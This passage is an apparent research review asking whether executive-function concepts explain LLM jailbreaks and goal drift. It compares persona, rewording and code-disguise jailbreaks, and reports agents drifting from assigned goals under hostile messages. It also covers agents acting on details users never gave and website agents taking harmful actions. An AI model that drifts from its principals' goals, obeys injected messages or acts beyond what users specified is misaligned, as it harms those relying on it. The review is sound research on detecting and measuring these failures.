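Jailbreaks are most clearly sorted by what happens to the harm signal before the reply begins. Chua and colleagues measured this for three families of attack. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request with another model removed the harm signal. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both signals, and the model represented the prompt much like a harmless one.

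Persona and role-play jailbreaks are therefore the best candidates for failures of inhibition, and Chowdhury and colleagues' results also suggest this. Many persuasion jailbreaks are candidates too, since the harm signal often persists. But a learned ranking of goals is still a plausible alternative explanation. Developers train some models to stay in an assigned role, and a model may have learned that this instruction takes priority over refusing. Restoring refusal by changing the model's internal state does not rule this out, because a ranking of goals would also have to be stored in that state.

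Mismatched generalisation explains requests disguised as code better than failed inhibition does. The model can read the code, but its safety training did not teach it to recognise harm in that form. The same is probably true of requests in languages and formats that safety training hardly covered. Stronger inhibition would not prevent these failures, but broader training might.

Jailbreaks that reword the request are harder to classify. The loss of the harm signal suggests a failure of recognition, but Chua and colleagues found that the refusal signal was still active before the model answered. Swain and Dutta found their suppressed features using the same method of rewording. If the loss of recognition also occurs in the models they studied, those features may have been harm detectors, in which case their jailbreaks would not be failures of inhibition. Testing this would require measuring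 the harm signal and the suppressed features in the same model, on the same requests.

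## Do models neglect instructions and goals that they can still state?

Language models sometimes state a goal correctly and then act against it. But most cases of instruction drift and goal drift have other explanations that fit at least as well, such as copying earlier behaviour or following a different instruction. Researchers have rarely asked models what they were supposed to be doing. In the most detailed experiments where they did, the agents that drifted most were also the most likely to describe the wrong goal.

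The fifth prediction is that a model that breaks a rule should still be able to state it. The third is that errors should rise with load or when conflict is rare, and that reminders should help. Neither result is convincing by itself, because a model can copy a rule from its context window, and a reminder can work by clarifying which of two instructions the developer meant.

### What else could look like neglect?

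Suppose the chatbot that should reply in French has switched to English. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different results. The chatbot may have neglected the instruction, given priority to a user who writes in English, imitated the English in its last few replies, or judged that the user doesn't understand French and would rather have a useful answer.

| Explanation | What the model says its instruction is | What should bring back the French |
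|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Reply in French | A reminder |
| Imitation of earlier text | Reply in French, or whatever the recent replies suggest | Removing the English replies |
| Conflict between instructions | Both instructions, or the one it ranks higher | Saying which instruction has priority |
| Choice of another goal | Reply in French, with a reason for not doing so | Removing the reason |

Neglect and imitation can also occur together, since a long run of similar replies could create a habit that a weakly maintained goal fails to override. Evidence that a model copies its context is therefore compatible with neglect, but the failure counts as neglect only if the model can still state what it should be doing.

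### Does an instruction fade as a conversation grows?

The best-known evidence that chatbots follow instructions less as a conversation goes on comes from 2023 models. Li and colleagues had two chatbots talk to each other, then went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a test question. To test an instruction to answer in French, for example, they asked what the chatbot does in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated how likely it was that the answer was in French. They tested 100 instructions, each with its own scoring program, and averaged the results over 200 conversations.

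After also testing the chatbots with a partner that had no instruction, the researchers concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the drift, even though the chatbots' tendency to adopt that instruction looks like imitation.

Li and colleagues then examined attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In the attention head they plotted, the share of weight on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the share fell only because the conversation was getting longer, it would fall with every new token, no matter who wrote it. They suggest that the vectors for a model's own words stay within a narrow region, while another speaker's words widen it.

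Li and colleagues point out that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. The plot covers one attention head in 12 conversations, and they used a different model for their main drift experiment. Their remedy, which increases the weight on the system prompt while the model runs, provides somewhat better evidence. It balanced instruction following and general performance better than repeating the system prompt before every user message did. Low attention may therefore contribute to drift, although strengthening an instruction could help whatever the cause. The experiment scored only what the chatbots did, so it doesn't show whether they could still have stated their instructions.

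Models can also go wrong long before an instruction has had time to fade. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete task descriptions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In a maths problem, the user might first ask how much profit Josh made on a house, then give the purchase price and repair costs in later messages. The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations.

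Models performed 39% worse on average when the details arrived in pieces across several messages than when they received the full description at once. GPT-4.1 scored 93% on database queries with the full description and 46% with the pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, models kept about 95% of their full-description performance, so splitting the description lost little information.

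Fading is an unlikely explanation because most of these conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting the description over two messages made the results much less reliable. The models had not lost the ability to do the tasks. Across ten runs of the same task, their best scores fell by only about 16%, while the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled.

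Premature commitment is a better explanation. The models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with guesses and then built on what they had written. On the coding and maths tasks, average performance was 31% when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth. This comparison is observational, so the tasks that invited early answers may have differed in other ways.

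The results with reminders support the same conclusion. Repeating all the earlier requirements in every message improved performance by 15–20%. Ending with a message that listed every requirement and said that the previous answers were wrong also helped. But neither method worked as well as giving the model the same list in a new conversation. After a reminder, the model has all the information it needs, but its earlier answers are still in the conversation and can mislead it. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect their requirements and start again, which resembles the artificial break that helped models ignore overwritten values in memory tests.

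Neglect may still play a part, since the models gave too little weight to messages from the middle of a conversation. But the study scored only their answers and did not test whether they could list the requirements, so it cannot show that they knew about the details they left out.

### Rules that have to wait

Some instructions matter only later, such as a request to end a reply with a particular phrase. In psychology, prospective memory is the ability to remember an intention and carry it out at the right time. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested something similar in three models with more than 8,000 prompts. A typical prompt asked for writing that followed a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, and then added an unrelated task. A program checked whether the whole reply followed the rule, and the table shows how often it did.

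| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| A trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| An article to summarise | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 2–21%, while its main results show drops of about 1 to 20 percentage points. All three models did worst with five arithmetic problems, which is consistent with the third prediction, but the decline was uneven, with DeepSeek following the rule more often with three problems (84.4%) than with one.

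Another version of the prompts added reminders, putting the rule under a heading in capital letters and ending with an instruction to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no added task. But this version also left out the original writing task, so a model that previously had to write an essay and solve a problem now only had to solve the problem. The increase therefore can't be attributed entirely to the reminders.

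A separate experiment is more informative because it added the closing reminder and changed nothing else. It used one to five rules at a time. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that followed every rule by only 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In some conditions, compliance fell by 20 points or more. Each condition had only ten prompts, so the figures for individual conditions are unreliable, but the average gains are weak evidence that a general reminder restores a neglected rule.

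Adding rules reduced compliance more than adding arithmetic did. o4-mini followed all five rules in 55% of its replies with no arithmetic and in 32.5% with three problems to solve. These figures overstate the problem, since a model that independently follows each of five rules 90% of the time will follow all five only 59% of the time. On the same assumption, o4-mini's scores correspond to about 89% and 80% per rule, compared with 100% and 97% when there was only one rule. Compliance with each rule still fell, much as people neglect more rules when their instructions become more complicated.

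The type of rule also mattered. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points. Compliance with bans on particular words held up in all three models. Compliance with bans on commas held up in two and fell by 11 points in DeepSeek. This pattern is hard to explain as a failure of inhibition. Commas are habitual in written English, so a model has to suppress them repeatedly, yet DeepSeek's compliance fell less on this rule than on adding a phrase at the end.

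Mittal suggests that a ban stays relevant throughout the reply because it applies to every token, while a required ending becomes relevant only after hundreds of tokens about something else. Goal maintenance explains this better than inhibition does, and people also neglect rules more often when they rarely have occasion to use them. But an instruction to use only capital letters also applies throughout, and compliance with it still fell by 17 to 22 points. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

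Many of the failures may not be lapses. For example, one prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly, then wrote the summary. The checking program counted this as a failure, but a person might easily have read the instruction as applying only to the song.

Mittal inspected 187 replies in which a model completed the added task correctly but broke a rule that it had followed without that task. In 169 of them, covering four of the five categories of error, the model followed the rule in one part of its reply and dropped it in another. In one of the clearer slips, Llama answered a question about ships almost entirely in capitals, as instructed, but wrote "Binnacle", the name for a compass housing, with ordinary capitalisation, apparently because the word is usually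 written that way. Mittal did not ask the models to state the rules, so these results do not test the fifth prediction directly.

### How past behaviour pulls agents off course

In the simulated investment fund that Arike and colleagues used, profitable companies had high emissions and clean ones had low returns, so an agent could pursue one goal only by giving up the other. The researchers compared each run under pressure with a run without it:

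drift through action = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

If an agent spent 80% of its budget on the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. Negative scores counted as zero. When agents had to switch goals, a second score measured drift through inaction, which meant keeping stocks they should have sold.

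A brief statement of the goal did little to stop the agent from drifting when it received the hostile news and emails. Drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other consideration.

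Switching goals was harder. Agents first pursued profit for up to 64 simulated quarters and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by buying the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier activity. In general, agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

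The agents probably drifted mainly because the history recorded their own past actions, rather than because it was long. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, most drift scores fell sharply. When they instead deleted the history but left the agent with the same portfolio, drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase.

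To test this further, the researchers replaced the agents' past replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also imperfect because an agent that copies the random text cannot trade, so it gets the maximum drift score without showing any preference for profit.

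Menon and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their score depends on what the agent owns at each step, so it can return to zero if the agent recovers:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with 75% of its money in the right stocks and 25% in the wrong ones scores 0.25. Newer models, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of hostile messages.

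The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction and often drifted further. Models that reasoned first resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter interim goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

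A model's own history can have the same effect. In another experiment, agents sought profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" As with the agents that kept returning to a broken group of tools, earlier behaviour acts as a habit that the current instruction has to override.

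### Acting without a task

Context can drive an agent's actions even when the agent has no goal to follow. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of simulated household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could take an action or ask the user a question. About 83% of the 20,000 responses from five models were ordinary actions.

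GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81% of its responses to household tasks, 37% of those to science tasks and 95% of those to shopping tasks. In household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time when the preceding steps made the next action obvious, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. For example, if the agent had just picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the obvious next action was to open the safe.

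Many models acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of its 960 shopping actions, and Liu and colleagues' judge model classified all 920 as relying on details the user had not given. Qwen3.5-Plus bought grey curtains after reasoning that grey must be the right colour because it had already selected it.

This is not goal neglect, because the models had not been given a goal. Some of the actions were also harmless, and a model that opens a safe in a simulation may just be exploring. Buying the curtains is harder to defend. Agents also rarely asked questions in full tasks whose descriptions were incomplete or contradictory. They could ask for the missing requirements, but they asked nothing in 82% of 2,250 attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on the science tasks fell from 84% with complete descriptions to 52% with the flawed ones.

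Training may explain part of this. An agent often learns by predicting the recorded actions of another agent, and many of those actions, such as buying a product after selecting all its options, are obvious from the situation. A model can learn to predict the purchase without checking whether the options match what the user wanted.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training seven open models on recorded actions and then changing the task so that the recorded action was wrong. In household tasks, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action 0.6% of the time before training and 14.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 6% to 55% for Ministral-8B, and it rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The models' attention to the task description generally fell during training.

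The researchers then measured how much better the model predicted the recorded response when given the correct task than when given a similar but different one, and added a penalty during training if this advantage shrank. Qwen3-8B then repeated fewer unsuitable actions, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Training can therefore be part of the reason a model uses a goal poorly, and it also seems to be part of the reason recognising harm is only weakly connected to refusing.

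### What do drifting agents say their goal is?

Arike and colleagues ended each run that involved a change of goal by prompting the agent with "Please state the goal that you are generally following", and used another model to classify the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which barely drifted, always named the assigned goal. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, described a different or mixed goal in a large majority of the runs that also included hostile messages.

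This counts against neglect, but the question was not ideal because an agent that knew it had strayed could truthfully answer that it was now following a different goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku could still correctly describe both phases of its instructions, including the requirement to focus only on emissions in the second, but it said that it had eventually abandoned the environmental limits and was selecting stocks for their returns.

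Other results fit neglect better. When agents switched goals without hostile messages, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku after the longest interim phases but was less likely to state the wrong goal. In another run, GPT-4o restated its goal of cutting emissions and then chose two heavily polluting companies to sell. Restating the goal seems to have reminded it, though this is a single example. Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues compared runs where the goal was restated partway through with runs where it wasn't.

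Most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested recognised when an interim goal had ended, but some did not fully act on it. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and that two weak holdings were "prime candidates for sale", but it kept them because it had received "no explicit sell orders". This meets a stricter standard than stating a rule, because the model also worked out what the rule required in that situation.

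Even this may have been a misunderstanding. Qwen3-235B seemed to treat selling as something that needed permission, although its instructions allowed it to sell old investments and directed it to put the whole budget into suitable stocks. Unclear instructions certainly affected GPT-5-mini. After taking over from the drifting agent, it had trouble returning fully to its goal until the researchers added the sentence about using old investments as well as new money. That sentence made little difference to most of the other models.

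Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on responses that began by restating the task, to see whether this would keep it focused. In one household task, the model had to put two phones in a safe. While holding the first phone, it restated the task correctly and then put the phone in a drawer, which was the action recorded for the original task. The researchers confirmed that it could have gone to the safe instead. During this training, the model became more likely to repeat old actions that no longer suited the task, so restating the goal was not enough to make the model act on it.

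The most systematic evidence of these failures comes from the website agents in *SEAM*, which took harmful actions even though they had rejected most of them in a separate check. This supports the fifth prediction, but most of the support comes from that check, which was outside the task, and from a few individual transcripts.

### Conflicting orders and deliberate choices

An agent can also depart from its goal because it prioritizes someone else's instruction. To test this, Menon and colleagues put the goal of making a profit in the system prompt, followed it immediately with a user request for lower emissions, and sent no hostile messages. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, usually followed the user.

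A learned ranking of instructions does not seem to explain drift, because the models that obeyed the user were not the ones most easily influenced by hostile messages and a misleading history. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more than any model except the two GPT models, but it drifted in several situations where Gemini resisted. Although the comparison covers only a handful of models, it suggests that testing whose instructions a model follows is a poor substitute for testing whether it drifts.

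Deliberate choice is harder to rule out. Arike and colleagues found that hostile messages worked best when they appealed to values that developers train into models, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. For example, an email about helping pension funds was more persuasive than a blunt demand for higher profits. It is not obvious why an agent that had merely lost track of its goal would respond to the quality of the argument.

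The problem is clearest in a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, in which agents manage the queue in a hospital emergency room. The agents are instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of medical need. Critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models usually followed the instruction, and most also recovered well after taking over from a weaker agent. But an agent that moves a critical, uninsured patient to the front may understand its instructions and refuse to follow them. Refusals and lapses count the same in the drift score, even though a developer would need to respond to them very differently.

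### What long tasks rule out

Whatever causes these failures, current models do not have a general inability to hold a goal. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on largely software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

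A model that routinely forgot its goal could not succeed on half of all tasks that take people 27 hours. Suppose a model loses its goal at random, at a steady rate, and always fails the task when it does. To reach that success rate, its chance of losing the goal could be at most roughly 2.5% per hour of human work, since 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5. The real rate could be higher if the model notices some lapses and recovers. Models may also take more or less time than people, so the calculation does not show how long an agent can keep a goal in clock time.

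These tasks make the goal easier to maintain in one respect, because the work itself provides reminders of it. Failing tests show the agent that it hasn't finished, and fixing the program is usually the most natural next step. The goal and the habitual response therefore call for the same action, as they do on a congruent Stroop trial. By contrast, a rule against editing certain files may be irrelevant for hours and then conflict with the quickest way to finish. Checking the finished program may not reveal that the agent broke the rule.

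An agent could therefore have a long time horizon and still neglect a rule that seldom applies, and under the third prediction such rules should be neglected most. The agent studies test something different, because their hostile messages and misleading histories constantly push the agent away from its goal. A closer test would give an agent a long task in which a restriction matters only once or twice, and compare runs with and without a reminder just before each occasion. The researchers would also need to ask whether the next action would break the restriction. They would have to ask this in a separate copy of the run, because the question would remind the agent of the restriction.

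## Do executive function scores predict safety failures?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model's executive function scores predict its safety failures. In people, executive function tests predict everyday behaviour poorly. In models, differences in size and general ability could also produce a correlation between scores and failures that has nothing to do with executive function. The second part of the sixth prediction, that scores should forecast lapses in ordinary use, therefore remains open.

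A test can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. But it needs incremental validity, meaning it must improve on the forecast that simpler measures already provide.

### Do the tests forecast behaviour in people?

Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, gave 522 adults 37 laboratory tasks, including Stroop, go/no-go and digit span tests, and 22 questionnaires on traits such as impulsivity. They reduced the results to five task scores and 12 questionnaire scores, then used each set to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, obesity and mental health. They tested the predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the models.

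The questionnaire scores explained 10% of the variation in an outcome on average and 29% at best. The task scores explained 1% on average and 6% at best. Even 6% corresponds to a correlation of only about .25 between predicted and actual outcomes.

Eisenberg and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the tasks predicted these outcomes poorly: the tasks may measure abilities that matter little for the outcomes, or the laboratory setting may be too artificial. Unreliable measurement is not the main reason. Single task measures were much less repeatable than questionnaire measures (average reliabilities of .45 and .80), but the five combined task scores were highly repeatable among the 150 people who took all the tasks and questionnaires twice.

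The questionnaires' advantage may be overstated, because participants also reported the outcomes. For example, people who drink heavily may call themselves impulsive because they know how much they drink, in which case the questionnaire partly measures the drinking itself.

Performance tests also correlate weakly with ratings of everyday executive function. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013), in *Do performance‐based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?*, reviewed 20 studies that reported 286 correlations between the two. Only 68 (24%) were statistically significant, and the median was .19, so a typical test and rating shared less than 4% of their variation. Toplak and colleagues concluded that the tests measure how efficiently people think, while the ratings measure how well they pursue their goals.

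Other research also finds that executive function tasks correlate weakly with self-reports and daily activity. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* describes a meta-analysis of 282 samples by Duckworth and Kern, in which the average correlation between tasks and self-reports ranged from −.02 to .18 across 12 kinds of task. In *Self-report versus performance based executive functioning in people with psychotic disorders*, self-reports were associated with every area of daily activity studied, while the performance test had only a small association with mobility.

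If language models are like people in this respect, their Stroop scores will be poor predictors of their susceptibility to jailbreaks. But the human results do not settle the question, because models differ from one another far more than healthy adults do, and researchers can observe a model's failures directly instead of relying on self-reports.

### Has anyone tested this in models?

No published study seems to have correlated models' inhibition, working memory or set-shifting scores with their resistance to jailbreaks. Arike and colleagues and Menon and colleagues did not compare drift with such scores in their goal drift experiments either.

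Several papers use the vocabulary of executive function without testing whether executive function scores predict safety failures. Hou and colleagues compared psychological tests only with one another, and Haznitrama and colleagues compared them with benchmarks of general ability. Ye did not separately measure whether agents that adapted badly to a broken tool were also less safe.

The closest result comes from Menon and colleagues, who found that a model's tendency to prioritize the system prompt over the user poorly predicts goal drift. However, that tendency is not an executive function, and the study covered only eight model variants. A study of eight independent models would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation were about .85 or stronger.

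Small samples can also produce correlations that later disappear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for agents. In one, a model judges whether recorded actions were safe. The other measures whether the model carries out harmful tasks itself. Among the first seven models, those that judged the records better seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks (the two safety scores had a correlation of −.64). With 18 models, the correlation was .02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least .5 in either direction.

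### How general ability could mislead

Larger models tend to score higher on psychological tests, as CogBattery's results show. If they also resisted jailbreaks better for an unrelated reason, such as more thorough safety training, Stroop scores would correlate with jailbreak resistance even if inhibition played no part in it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues developed a simple check for this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the 26 chat models, the score captured about 71% of that variation. They then correlated the capability scores with results on a range of safety benchmarks, with higher always meaning safer.

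| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | .82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks that another model refines | −.43 |
| Resisting strings of characters optimised to defeat refusal | −.28 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −.67 |

The first two benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". By contrast, more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was −.31, but with 26 models, this is compatible with true values from roughly −.63 to .08.

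Later work suggests that whether more capable models are safer depends on both the type of attack and the attacker. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that more capable small models were better at refusing openly harmful requests but more likely to comply with some disguised ones, perhaps because they followed instructions better. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other models in more than 600 pairings and found that attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

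Low ability can also make an agent look safe, since an agent that cannot operate a phone rarely gets far enough to do harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) dealt with this by counting safe choices only when an agent had produced a relevant action. Across eight agents, general ability correlated at .91 with producing such an action but only .24 with choosing safely. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 did almost equally well on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), yet Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

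### A worked example

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures are related once a third has been taken into account. Here, the question is whether a Stroop score still goes with jailbreak resistance among models of the same size:

partial correlation = (test–resistance − test–size × resistance–size) / √[(1 − test–size²) × (1 − resistance–size²)]

Each pair of words stands for the correlation between those two measures. As an invented example, suppose the test correlates at .50 with resistance, which looks promising. But the test also correlates at .80 with size, and resistance correlates at .60 with size. Size alone would then produce a correlation of .80 × .60 = .48 between the test and resistance, leaving only .02 unexplained. Dividing .02 by √(.36 × .64) = .48 gives a partial correlation of about .04.

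In this example, model size explains 36% of the variation in resistance, and adding the Stroop score raises that to 36.1%. A developer who knew a model's size would learn almost nothing more about its resistance from its Stroop score.

The positive correlation between size and resistance is an assumption, and Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation between capability and resistance. The table also includes two invented cases with a negative relationship.

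| Case | Test and resistance | Test and size | Resistance and size | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size creates a false link | .50 | .80 | .60 | .04 |
| Size creates a false link in the other direction | −.24 | .80 | −.30 | 0 |
| Size hides a real link | 0 | .80 | −.30 | .42 |

In the second case, models with better Stroop scores are easier to jailbreak, but only because they are larger. In the third, models with better Stroop scores resist jailbreaks better than others of the same size. But larger models have better scores and are also easier to jailbreak, so the score seems not to predict resistance until we control for size. A simple correlation can therefore suggest a link that is only due to size, or hide a real one.

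Controlling for size may not be enough, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability. Suppose test scores and resistance are related only through general ability, which correlates with them at .80 and .60. If parameter count correlates with ability at .90, controlling for it still leaves a false partial correlation of about .16 between test scores and resistance. A broad capability score would be a better control, and it may be the only one available for commercial models whose size is secret.

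Controlling for ability could also remove some of the effect of executive function, because holding a goal in mind may be part of what makes a model capable. This matters for explaining jailbreaks, but the partial correlation is still the right figure for a developer who already knows how capable a model is and wants to predict them.

### What would the test add to a few direct attacks?

Developers can also estimate jailbreak resistance by trying a few jailbreaks. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this on 79 models in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave each new model a small sample from a set of 2,622 prompts and compared its replies with those of models they had already tested in full. A model whose replies resembled those of easily jailbroken models was probably easy to jailbreak too. They combined this estimate with the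 share of sampled prompts that jailbroke the new model.

With five prompts, the combined forecast was more accurate than assuming that a model would do as well as others from the same company. The best method, which also accounted for prompt difficulty, missed the true success rate by about 11 percentage points on average. An executive function test would have to predict more accurately than a forecast based on five prompts.

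Executive function scores could still predict safety failures. Comparing replies to harmless prompts worked about as well as comparing replies to harmful ones, so a model's answers to harmless questions can carry information about its safety. But tests of inhibition may be no more informative than other harmless questions, so a fair study would compare Stroop items with the same number of ordinary questions.

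Helm and colleagues also split their models at random, so a new model could have close relatives among those already tested. The forecasts might be worse for a model from an unfamiliar family.

Executive function tests are more useful when testing for a safety failure directly is slow. Trying five jailbreaks takes little time, but finding out whether an agent breaks a rarely relevant rule may take many runs, each lasting hours. A short test that predicted such violations even moderately well could be useful.

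### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would have to choose their scores before seeing any safety results. Otherwise, they could try several and report only the one that predicted safety failures. The choice can matter a lot. In Wang and colleagues' study, models' scores for recognising both safe and unsafe records correlated at .71 with a general knowledge test, but scoring the same answers on safe records alone reduced the correlation to .16. For inhibition, the score should be the extra errors that conflict causes, with neutral trials to check that the model can do the basic task. Models should also have the same reasoning settings and tools in the executive function tests as in the safety evaluations.

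The study should record each kind of failure separately. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor fitted models' scores badly and explained only 47% of the variation. Three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Even benchmarks with the same label can rank models differently, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that these rankings were less consistent for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks.

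Studies should also score refusals of harmless requests separately. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of roughly .7 for two of the main refusal benchmarks. A model that refused everything would have perfect jailbreak resistance, so a test that predicted this resistance might only be predicting a general tendency to refuse.

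If executive function explains these failures, each score should be most closely related to the failure that it is supposed to explain:

| Score | Failure it should predict best | Failure it should predict less well |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition: extra errors under conflict | Persona jailbreaks, in which the model still detects the harm | Harmful requests disguised as code |
| Goal maintenance: extra errors when conflict is rare | Instruction drift | Harmful requests disguised as code |
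| Set shifting: errors that follow the old rule | Failure to return from an interim goal | Jailbreaks |

The most important comparison is whether the inhibition score predicts jailbreaks better than it predicts drift. If it predicts both equally well, a general tendency to follow instructions is a simpler explanation. The theory could still be right, since holding back a response may depend on keeping a goal active. The evidence against it would be stronger if the score predicted jailbreaks disguised as code just as well as persona jailbreaks, because inhibition can't help a model that fails to detect the harm.

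The forecast should also work for unfamiliar models. Researchers could test it on model families left out of the analysis, as Hou and colleagues did. The first test would use capability, size and safety training as predictors, and the second would add the executive function scores. Safety training is the hardest of these to measure, but refusal rates for plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests could serve as a rough substitute.

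### How many models would it take?

If the true correlation is .3, a study needs about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Wang and colleagues had about 19 models for their main comparisons, which gives the same chance only if the true correlation is about .62 or more. Detecting a partial correlation of .04, as in the worked example, would require more than 4,000 models.

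Comparing two correlations takes more models than detecting one. Suppose an inhibition score correlates at .4 with jailbreak resistance and at .2 with resistance to drift, and the two kinds of resistance correlate at .3. Showing that the first correlation is larger would take about 240 independent models.

Models from the same family are not independent data points. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small models that other researchers had trained from scratch on 25 different collections of text. They made two copies of each model and gave both the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Two copies from the same original training run were vulnerable to almost exactly the same jailbreak prompts (a correlation of .984). The correlation was .811 for models from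 separate training runs on the same text.

Jailbreaks also tended to succeed about equally often on copies from the same run. The training text accounted for 49% of the variation in jailbreak success rates, and differences between runs on the same text accounted for another 32%. Two copies from one run share both of these sources, which together make up about four fifths of the variation, so testing both added little information.

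A rough calculation shows the effect on a larger study. Suppose 85 models come from 17 families of five, and models in the same family correlate at .7 on both the Stroop test and jailbreak resistance. The sample then provides about as much information on the link between the two as 29 independent models:

85 / (1 + 4 × .7 × .7) ≈ 29

With 29 models, researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about .5 or stronger. They may struggle to find enough independent models for the full study, since CogBattery's 54 models came from only 23 families.

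Chang and colleagues' models could partly avoid this problem. The 150 models all have about a billion parameters and had the same safety training, so neither size nor a developer's safety budget can explain why some are easier to jailbreak. The models are public, so anyone could give them a Stroop test. Comparing the three runs on each collection of text would also keep the training data constant. The main risk is that models this small may do the basic task so badly that conflict hardly affects their scores, as happened with many models on CogBattery's flanker test.

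### Does training on conflict also reduce jailbreaks?

Even a well-controlled correlation could not show that better inhibition prevents jailbreaks. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training a model on conflict tasks and checking whether its safety improves. They would be comparing versions of the same model, so size could not explain the result.

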